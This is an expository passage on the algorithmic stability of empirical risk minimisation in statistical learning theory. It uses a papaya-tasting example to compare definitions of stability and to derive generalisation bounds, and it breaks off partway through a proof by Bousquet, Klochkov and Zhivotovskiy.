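# Algorithmic stability of empirical risk minimisation, and why it usually needs a restricted hypothesis class or an explicit penalty

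## Learning by minimising training error

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a basic machine learning method that takes a set of examples and a set of candidate prediction rules, and returns the rule with the lowest average error on the examples. That rule may not do as well on new cases, and algorithmic stability is one way to assess whether it will. A learning method is stable if changing one training example barely changes the errors of the rule it returns. For a stable method, the error on the training examples is a reasonable estimate of the error on new ones. ERM over a very large set of rules usually lacks this assurance, so practitioners narrow the set or add a penalty for complicated rules.

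### Examples, predictors and risk

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, introduce the subject with a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to tell from the colour and softness of a papaya whether it will taste good. A version with softness alone keeps the arithmetic short. Let x be softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), and let y be 1 for a tasty fruit and 0 for any other. The newcomer has tasted ten papayas, evenly spaced here for convenience:

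| Softness x | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasty y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each pair (x, y) is an example, and n is the number of examples, here 10. A predictor is a function f that turns any x into a guess at the label y. A loss function ℓ measures how wrong each guess is. For yes-or-no labels, the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one. For numerical labels, a common choice is the squared difference between the guess and y.

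The theory assumes that all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed probability distribution over pairs (x, y). The distribution can have any shape, and the learner does not know it. The same x may come with different labels, because of labelling mistakes or because x does not fully determine the label. Independence is the more demanding assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give drug discovery as a case that violates it. Testing a compound is expensive, so chemists choose by hand which ones to test, and the labelled compounds are not a representative sample.

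True error rates depend on the distribution of papayas, which the newcomer cannot see. Suppose softness is uniform between 0 and 1, and a papaya is tasty with probability 0.8 if its softness is at least 0.5, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. Two of the ten fruits then had the less likely outcome for their softness, the tasty one at 0.45 and the disappointing one at 0.75.

The risk of a predictor, or its true error, is its expected loss on a fresh example:

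R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The empirical risk, or training error, is its average loss on the n examples in hand:

R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

ERM is meant to find a predictor with low R, but the learner can compute only R_emp, so it minimises that instead. It also needs a hypothesis class, the set of predictors from which it may choose. A natural class for the papayas is the set of threshold rules, each of which predicts "tasty" whenever x is at least some t between 0 and 1. The risk of such a rule is 0.2 + 0.6 × |t − 0.5|. The best threshold, t = 0.5, still errs on a fifth of all fruit. Any other threshold gives the less likely label to every fruit between t and 0.5, which raises the chance of error on those fruit from 0.2 to 0.8.

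Of the ten papayas, any threshold above 0.35 and up to 0.45 misclassifies only the one at 0.75, while every other threshold misclassifies at least two. ERM therefore picks a threshold from that interval. If it picks the midpoint, t = 0.40, the training error is 0.10 and the risk is 0.26.

### What the law of large numbers covers

If a predictor f is fixed before seeing any of the n examples, its losses on them are independent, each with expected value R(f). By the law of large numbers, their average, R_emp(f), approaches R(f) as n grows, which seems to justify minimising training error. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows how quickly this happens. The probability that R_emp(f) and R(f) differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With ε = 0.1 and ten examples, this bound is 1.64, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With 200 examples it is less than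 4 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about four in a billion.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) points out that ERM selects its predictor using the same observations that are then used to evaluate it, so the argument from independence, which needs a predictor fixed beforehand, no longer applies. In the papaya example, the threshold 0.5 makes two mistakes in ten, which happens to match its risk of 0.20. ERM chooses 0.40 instead, because 0.40 classifies the untypical fruit at 0.45 correctly. This choice fits an accident of the sample, so training error falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while risk rises from 0.20 to 0.26.

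The more candidate rules there are, the more likely it is that at least one fits the sample by chance. If 1,024 rules each guess by independent coin flips, every one is wrong half the time on new fruit, and the law of large numbers holds for each one taken alone. But each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling all ten papayas correctly, so there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, and ERM would then return such a rule.

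If the hypothesis class is unrestricted, zero training error is always achievable. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider a classifier that stores the training labels, repeats them on the training inputs, and gives one fixed answer everywhere else. Their inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label changes at 0.5, with no noise. The classifier has training error 0 but risk 1/2, the same as random guessing. More data does not help, because the law of large numbers applies to a fixed function as n grows, and here each new example produces a different function with the same risk.

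### The gap and the quality of a predictor

The generalisation gap of the predictor f that the algorithm returns is R(f) − R_emp(f), which is how much worse f does on new cases than on the training examples. The excess risk is R(f) minus the lowest risk in the hypothesis class, which is the extra risk that comes from not knowing the distribution. Six predictors for the papayas show how much these two quantities can differ. The lowest achievable risk is 0.20, both among thresholds and among all functions.

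| Predictor | Training error | Risk | Gap | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tasty" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Threshold 0.5, fixed in advance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.40, from ERM | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Label of the nearest tasted fruit | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Stored labels, otherwise "not tasty" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Stored labels, otherwise threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

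The predictor in the first row is useless, but it has no gap between training error and true error, because half of all papayas are tasty both in the sample and on the island. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf make the same point in general terms, using "generalise well" to mean only that training error is a good estimate of true error.

The last row shows the reverse case. This predictor repeats the ten stored labels, including the exceptions, and follows the best threshold everywhere else. A fresh papaya almost never has exactly the same softness as a stored one, so the stored labels don't raise the risk, which is the lowest possible. The gap is still 0.20, because the predictor gets zero training error by repeating the labels it stored.

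The nearest-neighbour rule in the fourth row is a less contrived example of a predictor with a misleading training error. It copies the label of the closest training example, so its training error is zero. If a share p of labels is wrong because of noise, the rule errs when exactly one of the copied label and the new label is wrong, which happens at a rate of about 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.1, von Luxburg and Schölkopf get a risk of about 0.18 at any sample size, compared with a best possible risk of 0.10.

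A rule with low excess risk can still be wrong often, because excess risk compares it only with the best rule in the class. If the class contains only the two constant rules, "always tasty" and "never tasty", the first has an excess risk of zero but is wrong half the time.

For ERM there is a firm link between the two quantities. Write f for the predictor that ERM returns and g for the best predictor in the class. Then

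R(f) − R(g) = [R(f) − R_emp(f)] + [R_emp(f) − R_emp(g)] + [R_emp(g) − R(g)]

For the thresholds, the equation becomes 0.06 = 0.16 − 0.10 + 0. The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is never positive, because f has the lowest training error in the class. The third averages to zero over repeated samples, and the law of large numbers applies to it, because g depends on the distribution and not on the sample. On average, then, the excess risk of ERM is no larger than its generalisation gap, so a bound on the gap guarantees how well ERM does within its class. However, a large gap does not imply a large excess risk, as the last row of the table shows.

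### How large is the class, and how strongly does the search react?

One way to bound the gap is to bound it for every predictor in the class at once. Uniform convergence holds for a class if the largest difference between R_emp and R over the class shrinks to zero as n grows. For large n, whichever predictor ERM picks then has training error close to its risk. On the ten papayas, the largest difference among thresholds is just under 0.19, and more data would shrink it. Among all functions, the largest difference is 0.8, reached by the rule that repeats the stored labels and gives the less likely answer everywhere else, and it stays at 0.8 for any number of papayas.

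Whether uniform convergence holds depends on how rich the class is. Counting its members is too crude a measure, since even the class of thresholds is infinite. For yes-or-no predictors the right measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single papaya either way, but can never label the firmer of two papayas tasty and the softer one not. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that the dimension is 2 for intervals on a line and 4 for upright rectangles in the plane. They also warn that it is not a count of adjustable parameters, since a family of sine-wave classifiers with one parameter has infinite VC dimension, as does the class of all functions. In binary classification, uniform convergence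 holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and its value gives explicit bounds on the gap.

The analysis so far concerns the class, and treats the algorithm only as something that might choose any member of it. The other approach measures how far the algorithm's output moves when one example changes. Removing the papaya at 0.45 moves the ERM threshold from 0.40 to 0.45, which changes the prediction for 5 per cent of all fruit, and no other single removal moves it further. In *Stability and Generalization*, which introduced the most widely used definition of stability, Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) contrast the size of the space an algorithm searches with the way it searches. They want a bound for the one predictor that the algorithm returns, because the algorithm may never visit most of the class, and the class may be impossible to describe.

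Stability is therefore a property of a learning rule, not of a hypothesis class, as Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) stress in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*. A rule that always returns the threshold 0.5 uses the same class as ERM but does not react to any example. The same is true of a rule that always answers "tasty", which is perfectly stable but worthless, as in the first row of the table. Stability keeps the gap between training and test error small, but a good predictor also needs a low training error.

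The question about single examples dates from the 1970s and work on nearest-neighbour rules, for which bounds based on class size are uninformative. The k-nearest-neighbour rule predicts by majority vote among the k training examples closest to the new input. With k = 1 it can reproduce any labelling of any number of distinct points, so the set of predictors it might return has infinite VC dimension. Yet in 1977 Charles Stone proved that if k grows with n, but more slowly than n, the risk approaches the best possible value for every distribution.

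Nearest-neighbour rules have the advantage of being local. If the newcomer forgets the papaya at 0.75, the single-neighbour prediction changes only for softness between 0.70 and 0.80. In general, a given training example is among the k nearest to a fresh input with probability k/n, and otherwise removing it doesn't affect the prediction there. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, used this kind of locality to bound the difference between a local rule's true error and its leave-one-out error, which is the average loss on each training example of the predictor trained without it. They showed that the mean squared difference is at most a constant divided by n, whatever the distribution.

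Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, give the bound as (0.25 + 6k)/n + 4k/n². For a single neighbour and 1,000 examples this is about 0.006, or a typical difference of at most 0.08 between the estimate and the true risk. They explain that the guarantee does not cover training error because, with continuous inputs, the single-neighbour rule has zero training error whatever its risk, so no bound could connect the two. They found training error to be a reasonable estimate only for large k, where each example is one vote among many in its own prediction.

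## What it means for a learning algorithm to be stable

Removing one papaya from the sample moves the newcomer's ERM threshold from 0.40 to 0.45. The size of the resulting change in loss depends on where we measure it. In the worst case, a fresh papaya lies between the two thresholds and its 0–1 loss changes by 1. The average size of the change on a fresh papaya is 0.05. The risk changes less, from 0.26 to 0.23, because some of the new predictions correct an error and others introduce one. The loss on the removed papaya does not change, because that papaya lies exactly on the new threshold and still counts as tasty.

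A definition of stability must choose one of these measures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set out two other choices. The learner may lose an example or have it replaced with another, and the bound may hold on average over training sets, for nearly all of them, or for every one. They warn that many of the resulting notions are not comparable, and that slight changes to a definition can matter a great deal.

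### Four definitions based on removal

Let S be a training set of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, where each zᵢ is a pair (x, y). Write f for the predictor that the algorithm returns from S, f₋ᵢ for the one it returns from S without zᵢ, and ℓ(f, z) for the loss of f on z. Assume that losses lie between 0 and M and that the predictor doesn't depend on the order of the examples. Bousquet and Elisseeff give four definitions of stability in these terms.

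An algorithm has hypothesis stability β if, for every i, the average change in loss at a fresh example z is at most β:

E|ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(f₋ᵢ, z)| ≤ β

Here E averages over both the training set and z. Pointwise hypothesis stability measures the change at the removed example instead, and averages over training sets alone:

E|ℓ(f, zᵢ) − ℓ(f₋ᵢ, zᵢ)| ≤ β

Error stability compares the two risks, and the bound must hold for every training set S and every i:

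|R(f) − R(f₋ᵢ)| ≤ β

Uniform stability involves no averaging. For every S, every i and every possible example z,

|ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(f₋ᵢ, z)| ≤ β

In all four cases β depends on n, and Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable if its β falls like 1/n.

### Which notion implies which

Uniform stability implies the other three with the same β. Its bound holds for every training set and every example, so it also holds for any average over them, including the difference between two risks, which is an average of differences in loss.

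With the definitions as written, hypothesis stability does not imply error stability, although Bousquet and Elisseeff say it does. For any single training set, the change in risk is at most the average change in loss at a fresh example. Hypothesis stability bounds the average of that quantity over training sets, so E|R(f) − R(f₋ᵢ)| ≤ β. This limits the change in risk for a typical training set, but error stability has to hold for every training set, however improbable.

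A majority rule shows the difference between hypothesis stability and error stability. Suppose that 90 per cent of the papayas on another island are tasty, and that a learner ignores softness and predicts whichever label is more common in the sample, or "tasty" if there is a tie. With ten papayas, removing one changes the prediction only if exactly five are tasty and the removed one is tasty. This has probability about 0.0007, which shrinks exponentially as n grows, so hypothesis stability is excellent. But when the prediction does change, the risk jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, so error stability can't be better than 0.8 for any n.

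Hypothesis stability does imply error stability if error stability is also defined as an average. Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, use the mean squared change in risk, which is at most Mβ for an algorithm with hypothesis stability β.

A few artificial learning rules separate the remaining notions of stability. The table gives the smallest possible β for each under 0–1 loss. The first four rows use the original island, where half of all papayas are tasty.

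| Rule | Hypothesis | Pointwise | Error | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "tasty" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Tasty" if n is even, "not tasty" if n is odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored labels, otherwise "not tasty" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| "Tasty" on stored inputs and "not tasty" elsewhere if n is even, the reverse if n is odd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority label, ten papayas, 90 per cent tasty | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.8 | 1 |

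Removing one papaya from the training set changes every prediction made by the rule in the second row, but the rule's risk stays at 0.5. Error stability therefore does not imply hypothesis stability.

The third and fourth rows adapt two counterexamples from *Statistical Learning* (Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues, 2003), which show that neither hypothesis stability nor pointwise hypothesis stability implies the other. In the third row, the learner stores labels, so removing a papaya changes its prediction only at that papaya's softness, which a fresh papaya almost never has. At the removed papaya, however, the loss rises from 0 to 1 whenever the fruit was tasty, which is half the time. In the fourth row, removing a papaya reverses the prediction everywhere except at that papaya, where the change in n and the change from stored to unstored cancel out. If every papaya were tasty, this rule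 would have zero training error and a risk of 1 for even n, and the reverse for odd n, even though its pointwise hypothesis stability is perfect.

### Replacing an example

Now let a fresh example zᵢ′ take the place of zᵢ, and write fᵢ′ for the predictor that the algorithm returns from the new training set. The replace-one version of uniform stability requires the loss to change by at most γ for every training set, every replacement and every example z. Taking zᵢ out of the old training set leaves the same n − 1 examples as taking zᵢ′ out of the new one, so f and fᵢ′ are each one removal away from f₋ᵢ. Hence

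|ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(fᵢ′, z)| ≤ |ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(f₋ᵢ, z)| + |ℓ(f₋ᵢ, z) − ℓ(fᵢ′, z)| ≤ 2β

and γ is at most 2β. There is no such bound in the other direction. The rule that depends only on whether n is even has γ = 0, because a replacement leaves n unchanged, but β = 1.

The same two steps need more care when the comparison is at zᵢ. Pointwise hypothesis stability bounds the first term, ℓ(f, zᵢ) against ℓ(f₋ᵢ, zᵢ). In the second term neither predictor has zᵢ in its training set, so zᵢ acts as a fresh example, and the relevant bound is hypothesis stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff used pointwise hypothesis stability for both terms, an error that Mukherjee and colleagues pointed out. Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, corrected it by changing the definition to compare training sets of equal size:

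E|ℓ(f, zᵢ) − ℓ(fᵢ′, zᵢ)| ≤ β

Under the corrected definition, the rule in the fourth row of the table has the worst possible value, 1. In general, the corrected quantity is at most the sum of the hypothesis stability and the original pointwise stability.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a weaker notion, average replace-one stability. They compare the losses on the new example zᵢ′, which is in the training set of fᵢ′ but not in that of f, and bound the size of the average

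(1/n) × Σ E[ℓ(fᵢ′, zᵢ′) − ℓ(f, zᵢ′)]

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. This average is the expected generalisation gap with its sign reversed. Any algorithm with replace-one uniform stability γ satisfies the condition with the same γ, and the corrected pointwise notion is also sufficient. The converse fails because there is no absolute value inside the expectation, so increases and decreases in loss can cancel.

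One of their examples, put in terms of papayas, shows how. The learner predicts the majority label if the share of tasty fruit is more than about 0.83/√n from one half. Otherwise it predicts "tasty" if the number of tasty fruit is odd and "not tasty" if it is even. On an island where half the papayas are tasty, most samples fall under this second rule, where replacing a tasty papaya with one that isn't, or the reverse, flips the prediction. For large n, a random replacement flips the prediction more than a quarter of the time. However, the loss on the new papaya rises about as often as it falls, so the average signed change goes to zero.

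### Stability for almost every training set

Uniform stability excludes many reasonable algorithms. Kutin and Niyogi (2013), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, a paper first presented in 2002, consider ERM over a finite class. Unless the algorithm always returns the same predictor, some training set lies on the border between two choices, and replacing one example there switches from one predictor to the other. The size of that switch does not shrink as n grows. But such training sets may be very rare, as ties are in the majority example, so Kutin and Niyogi let the bound fail with a small probability δ. Each of their notions has two parameters, β and δ, and requires the following to hold with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the replacement zᵢ′:

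- Weak hypothesis stability: the loss changes by at most β at every possible example.
- Weak error stability: the risk changes by at most β.
- Cross-validation stability: the losses of f and fᵢ′ on the new example zᵢ′ differ by at most β.
- Overlap stability: the average loss on the n − 1 examples that both training sets share changes by at most β.

An algorithm has training stability if it has both cross-validation stability and overlap stability. Weak hypothesis stability implies training stability with the same β and δ, since a bound that holds at every example holds at both the new example and the shared ones.

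Cross-validation stability also implies weak error stability, though with worse constants. To compare f and fᵢ′ at a fresh example z, Kutin and Niyogi use a third training set, with z in position i. At z, its predictor usually differs from each of the other two by at most β, so f and fᵢ′ usually differ by at most 2β. Accounting for the exceptions gives weak error stability with parameters 2β + 2Mα and 2δ/α, for any α > 0. With α = 1/n these become 2β + 2M/n and 2nδ, which are only slightly worse if δ falls exponentially. The converse fails for the rule that stores labels and otherwise predicts "not tasty". Its risk never changes, but its loss on a tasty papaya depends on whether that papaya is in the training set.

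For ERM over a finite class with a single best predictor, weak hypothesis stability holds with β = 0 and an exponentially small δ. It can fail for an infinite class, even one as simple as the thresholds. In another of Kutin and Niyogi's examples, a true threshold determines every label without noise. The learner puts its own threshold between the softest "not tasty" fruit and the firmest "tasty" one, at a position that depends on the average softness of the sample. Replacing one fruit in the sample almost always moves the threshold slightly, and the 0–1 loss changes by 1 for any fruit between the old and new thresholds.

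The same learner has training stability with β = 0 and δ = 2/(n + 1). It always has zero training error, so its loss on the papayas that the two training sets share does not change. When trained on the old set, it can misclassify the new papaya only if that papaya lies closer to the true threshold than any papaya with the same label in that set. At most two of the n + 1 papayas, all drawn in the same way, are the closest on their side of the threshold, so the probability of misclassification is at most 2/(n + 1). This δ goes to zero as n grows, but Kutin and Niyogi's main result requires it to fall exponentially.

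Bounds on the average change and high-probability bounds are partly interchangeable. If a change is at most β except with probability δ, its average is at most β + Mδ. Conversely, if its average is at most β, then by Markov's inequality it exceeds any a > 0 with probability at most β/a. Mukherjee and colleagues use this to show that their leave-one-out cross-validation stability, a high-probability bound on the change at the removed example, is equivalent to pointwise hypothesis stability, meaning that one goes to zero if and only if the other does. Because the fourth rule in the table satisfies this stability condition and still fails to generalise, they also require that removing an example rarely changes the risk or the training error by much. ERM always meets the condition on training error, because removing an example changes the lowest achievable training error by at most M/(n − 1),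 as Rakhlin and colleagues show.

Some algorithms make random choices, such as the initial weights of a neural network. For these, Elisseeff and colleagues define random hypothesis stability, which also averages over the random choices. They keep those choices the same when an example is removed, so the comparison measures only the effect of removing it.

### The sample mean and nearest neighbours

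Rakhlin and colleagues describe uniform stability as a relaxation of the constant rule, which returns the same predictor whatever the training set. A uniformly stable algorithm behaves almost like a constant rule on similar training sets, but it can return very different predictors when the training sets differ a lot.

The sample mean is a simple example. Suppose that each label is a number between 0 and 1, and that the learner ignores x and always predicts the mean m of the n labels. Replacing yᵢ by yᵢ′ moves m by |yᵢ′ − yᵢ|/n, which is at most 1/n. Removing yᵢ moves it by

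|m − yᵢ|/(n − 1)

Since yᵢ is part of the mean, |m − yᵢ| is at most (n − 1)/n, so this movement is also at most 1/n. It reaches 1/n when yᵢ is 1 and all other labels are 0. Under the absolute loss |m − y|, β and γ are therefore both 1/n, so γ can be well below 2β. Under squared loss, both are at most 2/n.

The sample mean is also the constant with the lowest average squared error on the training set, so predicting it is ERM, and this rule is uniformly stable. For the papayas, m is the share of tasty fruit, and the majority rule rounds m to 0 or 1. The majority rule is also ERM over constants, under 0–1 loss, but near a tie a change of 1/n in m can change the prediction by 1.

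For k-nearest neighbours, hypothesis and uniform stability are far apart. Hypothesis stability is at most k/n, the probability that the removed example was among the k nearest to a fresh input. Even this overstates the effect, because one vote matters only when the others are almost evenly split. Bousquet and Elisseeff quote a sharper bound from Devroye and Wagner:

β ≤ (4/n) × √(k/(2π))

The sharper bound is k/n multiplied by 4/√(2πk), a factor that falls as k grows. With 1,000 examples and k = 25, it is about 0.008, compared with 0.025 for k/n. It is smaller than k/n when k is at least 3.

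These bounds apply at fresh examples. The single-nearest-neighbour rule has zero loss on every training example. If one example is removed, the rule's loss on it becomes that of a predictor trained on the others. On the papaya island, pointwise hypothesis stability therefore stays at about 0.32 however large n is. This fits Devroye and Wagner's finding that the rule's leave-one-out error is informative while its training error is not.

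Uniform stability is trivial for the majority vote, because there is always some training set where the vote is so close that losing one neighbour reverses it. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that it remains trivial under absolute loss, which is right if the learner outputs the winning label. If the learner instead reports the share of the k neighbours that are tasty, losing an example replaces at most one of the k votes, so the share moves by at most 1/k. This bound is nontrivial for large k, but it falls like 1/n only if k grows in proportion to n.

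### The 0–1 loss and a sloped substitute

The trouble with majority votes affects every classifier under 0–1 loss. Both losses in the definition of uniform stability are either 0 or 1, so the largest difference between them is 0 or 1. If it is 0, removing an example never changes any prediction, and neither does replacing one. Since n replacements can turn any training set of size n into any other, the algorithm must return the same predictor for all of them. Kutin and Niyogi state that a classifier with uniform stability below 1 is a constant algorithm. Uniform stability under 0–1 loss therefore can't be used to distinguish a good learning algorithm from a bad one.

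Bousquet and Elisseeff get around this by working with the score behind the classification. Let the labels be +1 for tasty and −1 for not tasty, and let the algorithm return a real-valued function g, whose sign is the predicted label. The product y·g(x), called the margin, is positive if the prediction is correct, and larger the further the score is from zero. In place of the jump from 1 to 0, they use a loss that slopes down over a width ρ:

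- 1 if y·g(x) ≤ 0
- 1 − y·g(x)/ρ if 0 < y·g(x) < ρ
- 0 if y·g(x) ≥ ρ

The sloped loss is never steeper than 1/ρ. If removing any one example from any training set changes the score by at most β at every x, this loss changes by at most β/ρ, so the algorithm has uniform stability β/ρ under it.

The majority rule's score is the mean of the labels, which now run from −1 to +1, so removing an example moves it by at most 2/n. With 1,000 papayas and ρ = 0.2, the rule's uniform stability under the sloped loss is at most 0.01. If exactly 500 of the papayas are tasty, the score is 0, which counts as an error on any fruit. Removing one papaya that isn't tasty raises the score to 1/999. The 0–1 loss on a tasty fruit then drops from 1 to 0, while the sloped loss drops only from 1 to about 0.995.

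The sloped loss is never smaller than the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on the risk measured with it is also an upper bound on the true error rate. However, it gives a higher training error, because correct predictions with a margin below ρ count as partial errors. A larger ρ improves stability but raises the training error further. Shrinking all the scores does not avoid this trade-off. Dividing g by ten divides β by ten, but it also divides every margin by ten, so ρ must be divided by ten to keep the training error the same, and β/ρ is unchanged.

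## How stability limits the gap between training error and true error

For a uniformly stable algorithm, the average gap between true error and training error is at most γ, and the proof takes a few lines. But a learner has only one training set and needs a bound on the gap for that set, which can be guaranteed except with some small probability δ. The first general bound of this kind dates from 2002, and researchers did not find one that is optimal up to constants until 2026.

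As before, f is the predictor trained on the set S, and fᵢ′ is the predictor trained on S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example zᵢ′. The algorithm's output does not depend on the order of its examples, losses lie between 0 and M, and γ is at most 2β.

### The average gap

The starting point is an identity for the expected gap:

E[R(f) − R_emp(f)] = E[ℓ(f, zᵢ′) − ℓ(fᵢ′, zᵢ′)]

The right-hand side is the average fall in loss at a fresh point when that point enters the training set in place of another. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove the identity by renaming examples:

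1. The predictor f has not seen zᵢ′, so its expected loss there is its expected risk: E[R(f)] = E[ℓ(f, zᵢ′)].
2. The order of the examples doesn't matter, so every training example has the same expected loss, and E[R_emp(f)] = E[ℓ(f, zᵢ)] for any i.
3. Both zᵢ and zᵢ′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging their names leaves every expected value as it was. The exchange turns f into fᵢ′ and zᵢ into zᵢ′, which gives E[ℓ(f, zᵢ)] = E[ℓ(fᵢ′, zᵢ′)].

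Subtracting the last expression from the one in step 1 gives the identity.

The identity holds whether or not the algorithm is stable. For the learner that stores its labels and otherwise answers "not tasty", both sides equal 0.5. For the learner that predicts the mean training label under squared loss, the expected loss is σ²(1 + 1/n) on a fresh label and σ²(1 − 1/n) on a training label, where σ² is the variance of the labels. The expected gap is therefore 2σ²/n, which is 0.05 for ten papayas when σ² = 0.25.

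If the algorithm has replace-one uniform stability γ, the difference inside the expectation never exceeds γ in size, and so

|E[R(f) − R_emp(f)]| ≤ γ ≤ 2β

For the mean of ten labels, γ is at most 0.2, four times the actual gap. For some other learners, the gap equals the bound. Suppose every papaya is tasty, and a learner predicts 0.5 + γ for papayas in its training set and 0.5 for all others. Under absolute loss, replacing one training example changes the loss on any papaya by at most γ. The training error is 0.5 − γ and the risk is 0.5, so the gap is γ for every training set.

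### A guarantee for a single training set

The average gap can be small because large positive and negative gaps cancel. A rule that ignores its data has γ = 0 and an expected gap of zero, but on any particular sample its training error still differs from its risk by chance. Feldman and Vondrak (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that the gap can be negative, so the bound on its average does not give even a weak guarantee for most training sets. Markov's inequality can't provide one because it applies only to quantities that are never negative.

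Bousquet and Elisseeff instead used McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any quantity computed from n independent examples. If replacing one example never changes the quantity by more than c, the quantity exceeds its expected value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2ε²/(nc²)).

Here the quantity is the gap R(f) − R_emp(f), and a replacement affects it in three ways:

- The risk changes by at most 2β, because the loss at every point changes by at most 2β.
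- The loss on each of the n − 1 examples common to both training sets changes by at most 2β, so their contribution to the training error changes by less than 2β.
- The loss on the old example gives way to the loss on the new one, which changes the training error by at most M/n.

So c is at most 4β + M/n. Setting the probability in McDiarmid's inequality equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = (4β + M/n) × √(n ln(1/δ)/2) = (4nβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

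The expected gap is at most 2β. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The bound has no term for the hypothesis class, so it applies even to a class with infinite VC dimension, as long as the algorithm is stable. Every quantity on the right-hand side except β can be computed from the training set or chosen in advance.

### Why β has to shrink like 1/n

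The term with M is ordinary sampling error, which falls like 1/√n and would be present even for a predictor fixed in advance. The term with β is roughly β√(8n ln(1/δ)), so it has an extra factor of √n compared with the bound on the average gap.

If β = 1/n, the extra factor stays constant as n grows. With a million examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is about 0.006. If β falls only like 1/√n, the factor grows like √n and cancels the fall in the square root. For example, if β is half of 1/√n, then a million examples give β = 0.0005 and 4nβ = 2,000. The square root is about 0.00122, so the bound is about 2.45, which is uninformative because losses lie between 0 and 1. More data would not help if β stayed at half of 1/√n, because the stability term would be about 2.45 for every n.

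Feldman and Vondrak note that γ is often of order 1/√n when a learner tunes a penalty, or the total step size of gradient descent, for the lowest expected error. The average gap is then small, but the 2002 bound does not guarantee a small gap for most training sets.

A rough calculation shows where the argument from McDiarmid's inequality is loose. Replacing one example changes the loss at each point z by an amount d(z) of size at most γ. The argument above allows the risk to rise by γ while the training error falls by γ. But the change in risk is the average of d over the population, and the change in training error is, apart from the replaced example, the average of the same d over the sample. If d were a fixed function, these two averages would differ by only about γ/√n. The combined effect of n independent examples is about √n times the effect of one, so the total would be about γ instead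 of γ√n. This isn't a proof, because d depends on the training set, but it gives the right answer.

### From a factor of √n to a factor of log n

Feldman and Vondrak made the first improvement. For losses between 0 and 1, they proved that the gap is below

8 × √((2γ + 1/n) × ln(8/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. This goes to zero whenever γ does. If γ is 1/√n, however, it falls only like n^(−1/4).

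Feldman and Vondrak's proof uses an idea from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any one person. The proof considers hypothetical runs of the algorithm on many independent training sets. If large gaps were common, the largest gap among these runs would be large on average, so it is enough to bound that average. Picking the run with the exact maximum would be unstable, because changing one example could change which run is picked. Feldman and Vondrak therefore pick a run at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its gap. Training and picking together are then stable, so the expected gap of the chosen run must be small.

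They also bounded the mean squared gap:

E[(R(f) − R_emp(f))²] ≤ 16γ² + 2/n

Bousquet and Elisseeff's earlier bound was 6β + 1/(2n), which is linear in the stability parameter β. Taking square roots shows that a typical gap is at most of order γ + 1/√n under the newer bound, compared with √β + 1/√n under the older one. To prove the newer bound, Feldman and Vondrak replace the training error with an estimate that evaluates each zᵢ on a predictor trained without it. Stability keeps this estimate within 2γ of the training error, and the rest of the proof shows that its n terms depend only weakly on one another.

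The result for the mean square suggested that a high-probability bound should also be linear in γ. In a second paper in 2019, Feldman and Vondrak came close, with a stability term of order γ log n × log(n/δ). Later that year, *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) reduced this term to γ log n × log(1/δ) with a much shorter proof.

Their proof works with moments. For a random quantity X, write ‖X‖ₚ for (E|X|ᵖ)^(1/p). By Markov's inequality, |X| exceeds e × ‖X‖ₚ with probability at most e^(−p), which equals δ when p = ln(1/δ). A moment bound that grows like √p therefore gives a bound on |X| that holds with probability at least 1 − δ and grows like √log(1/δ). If the moment bound grows like p, the bound on |X| grows like log(1/δ).

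To separate the effect of each example, Bousquet and colleagues define

gᵢ = E[R(fᵢ′) − ℓ(fᵢ′, zᵢ)]

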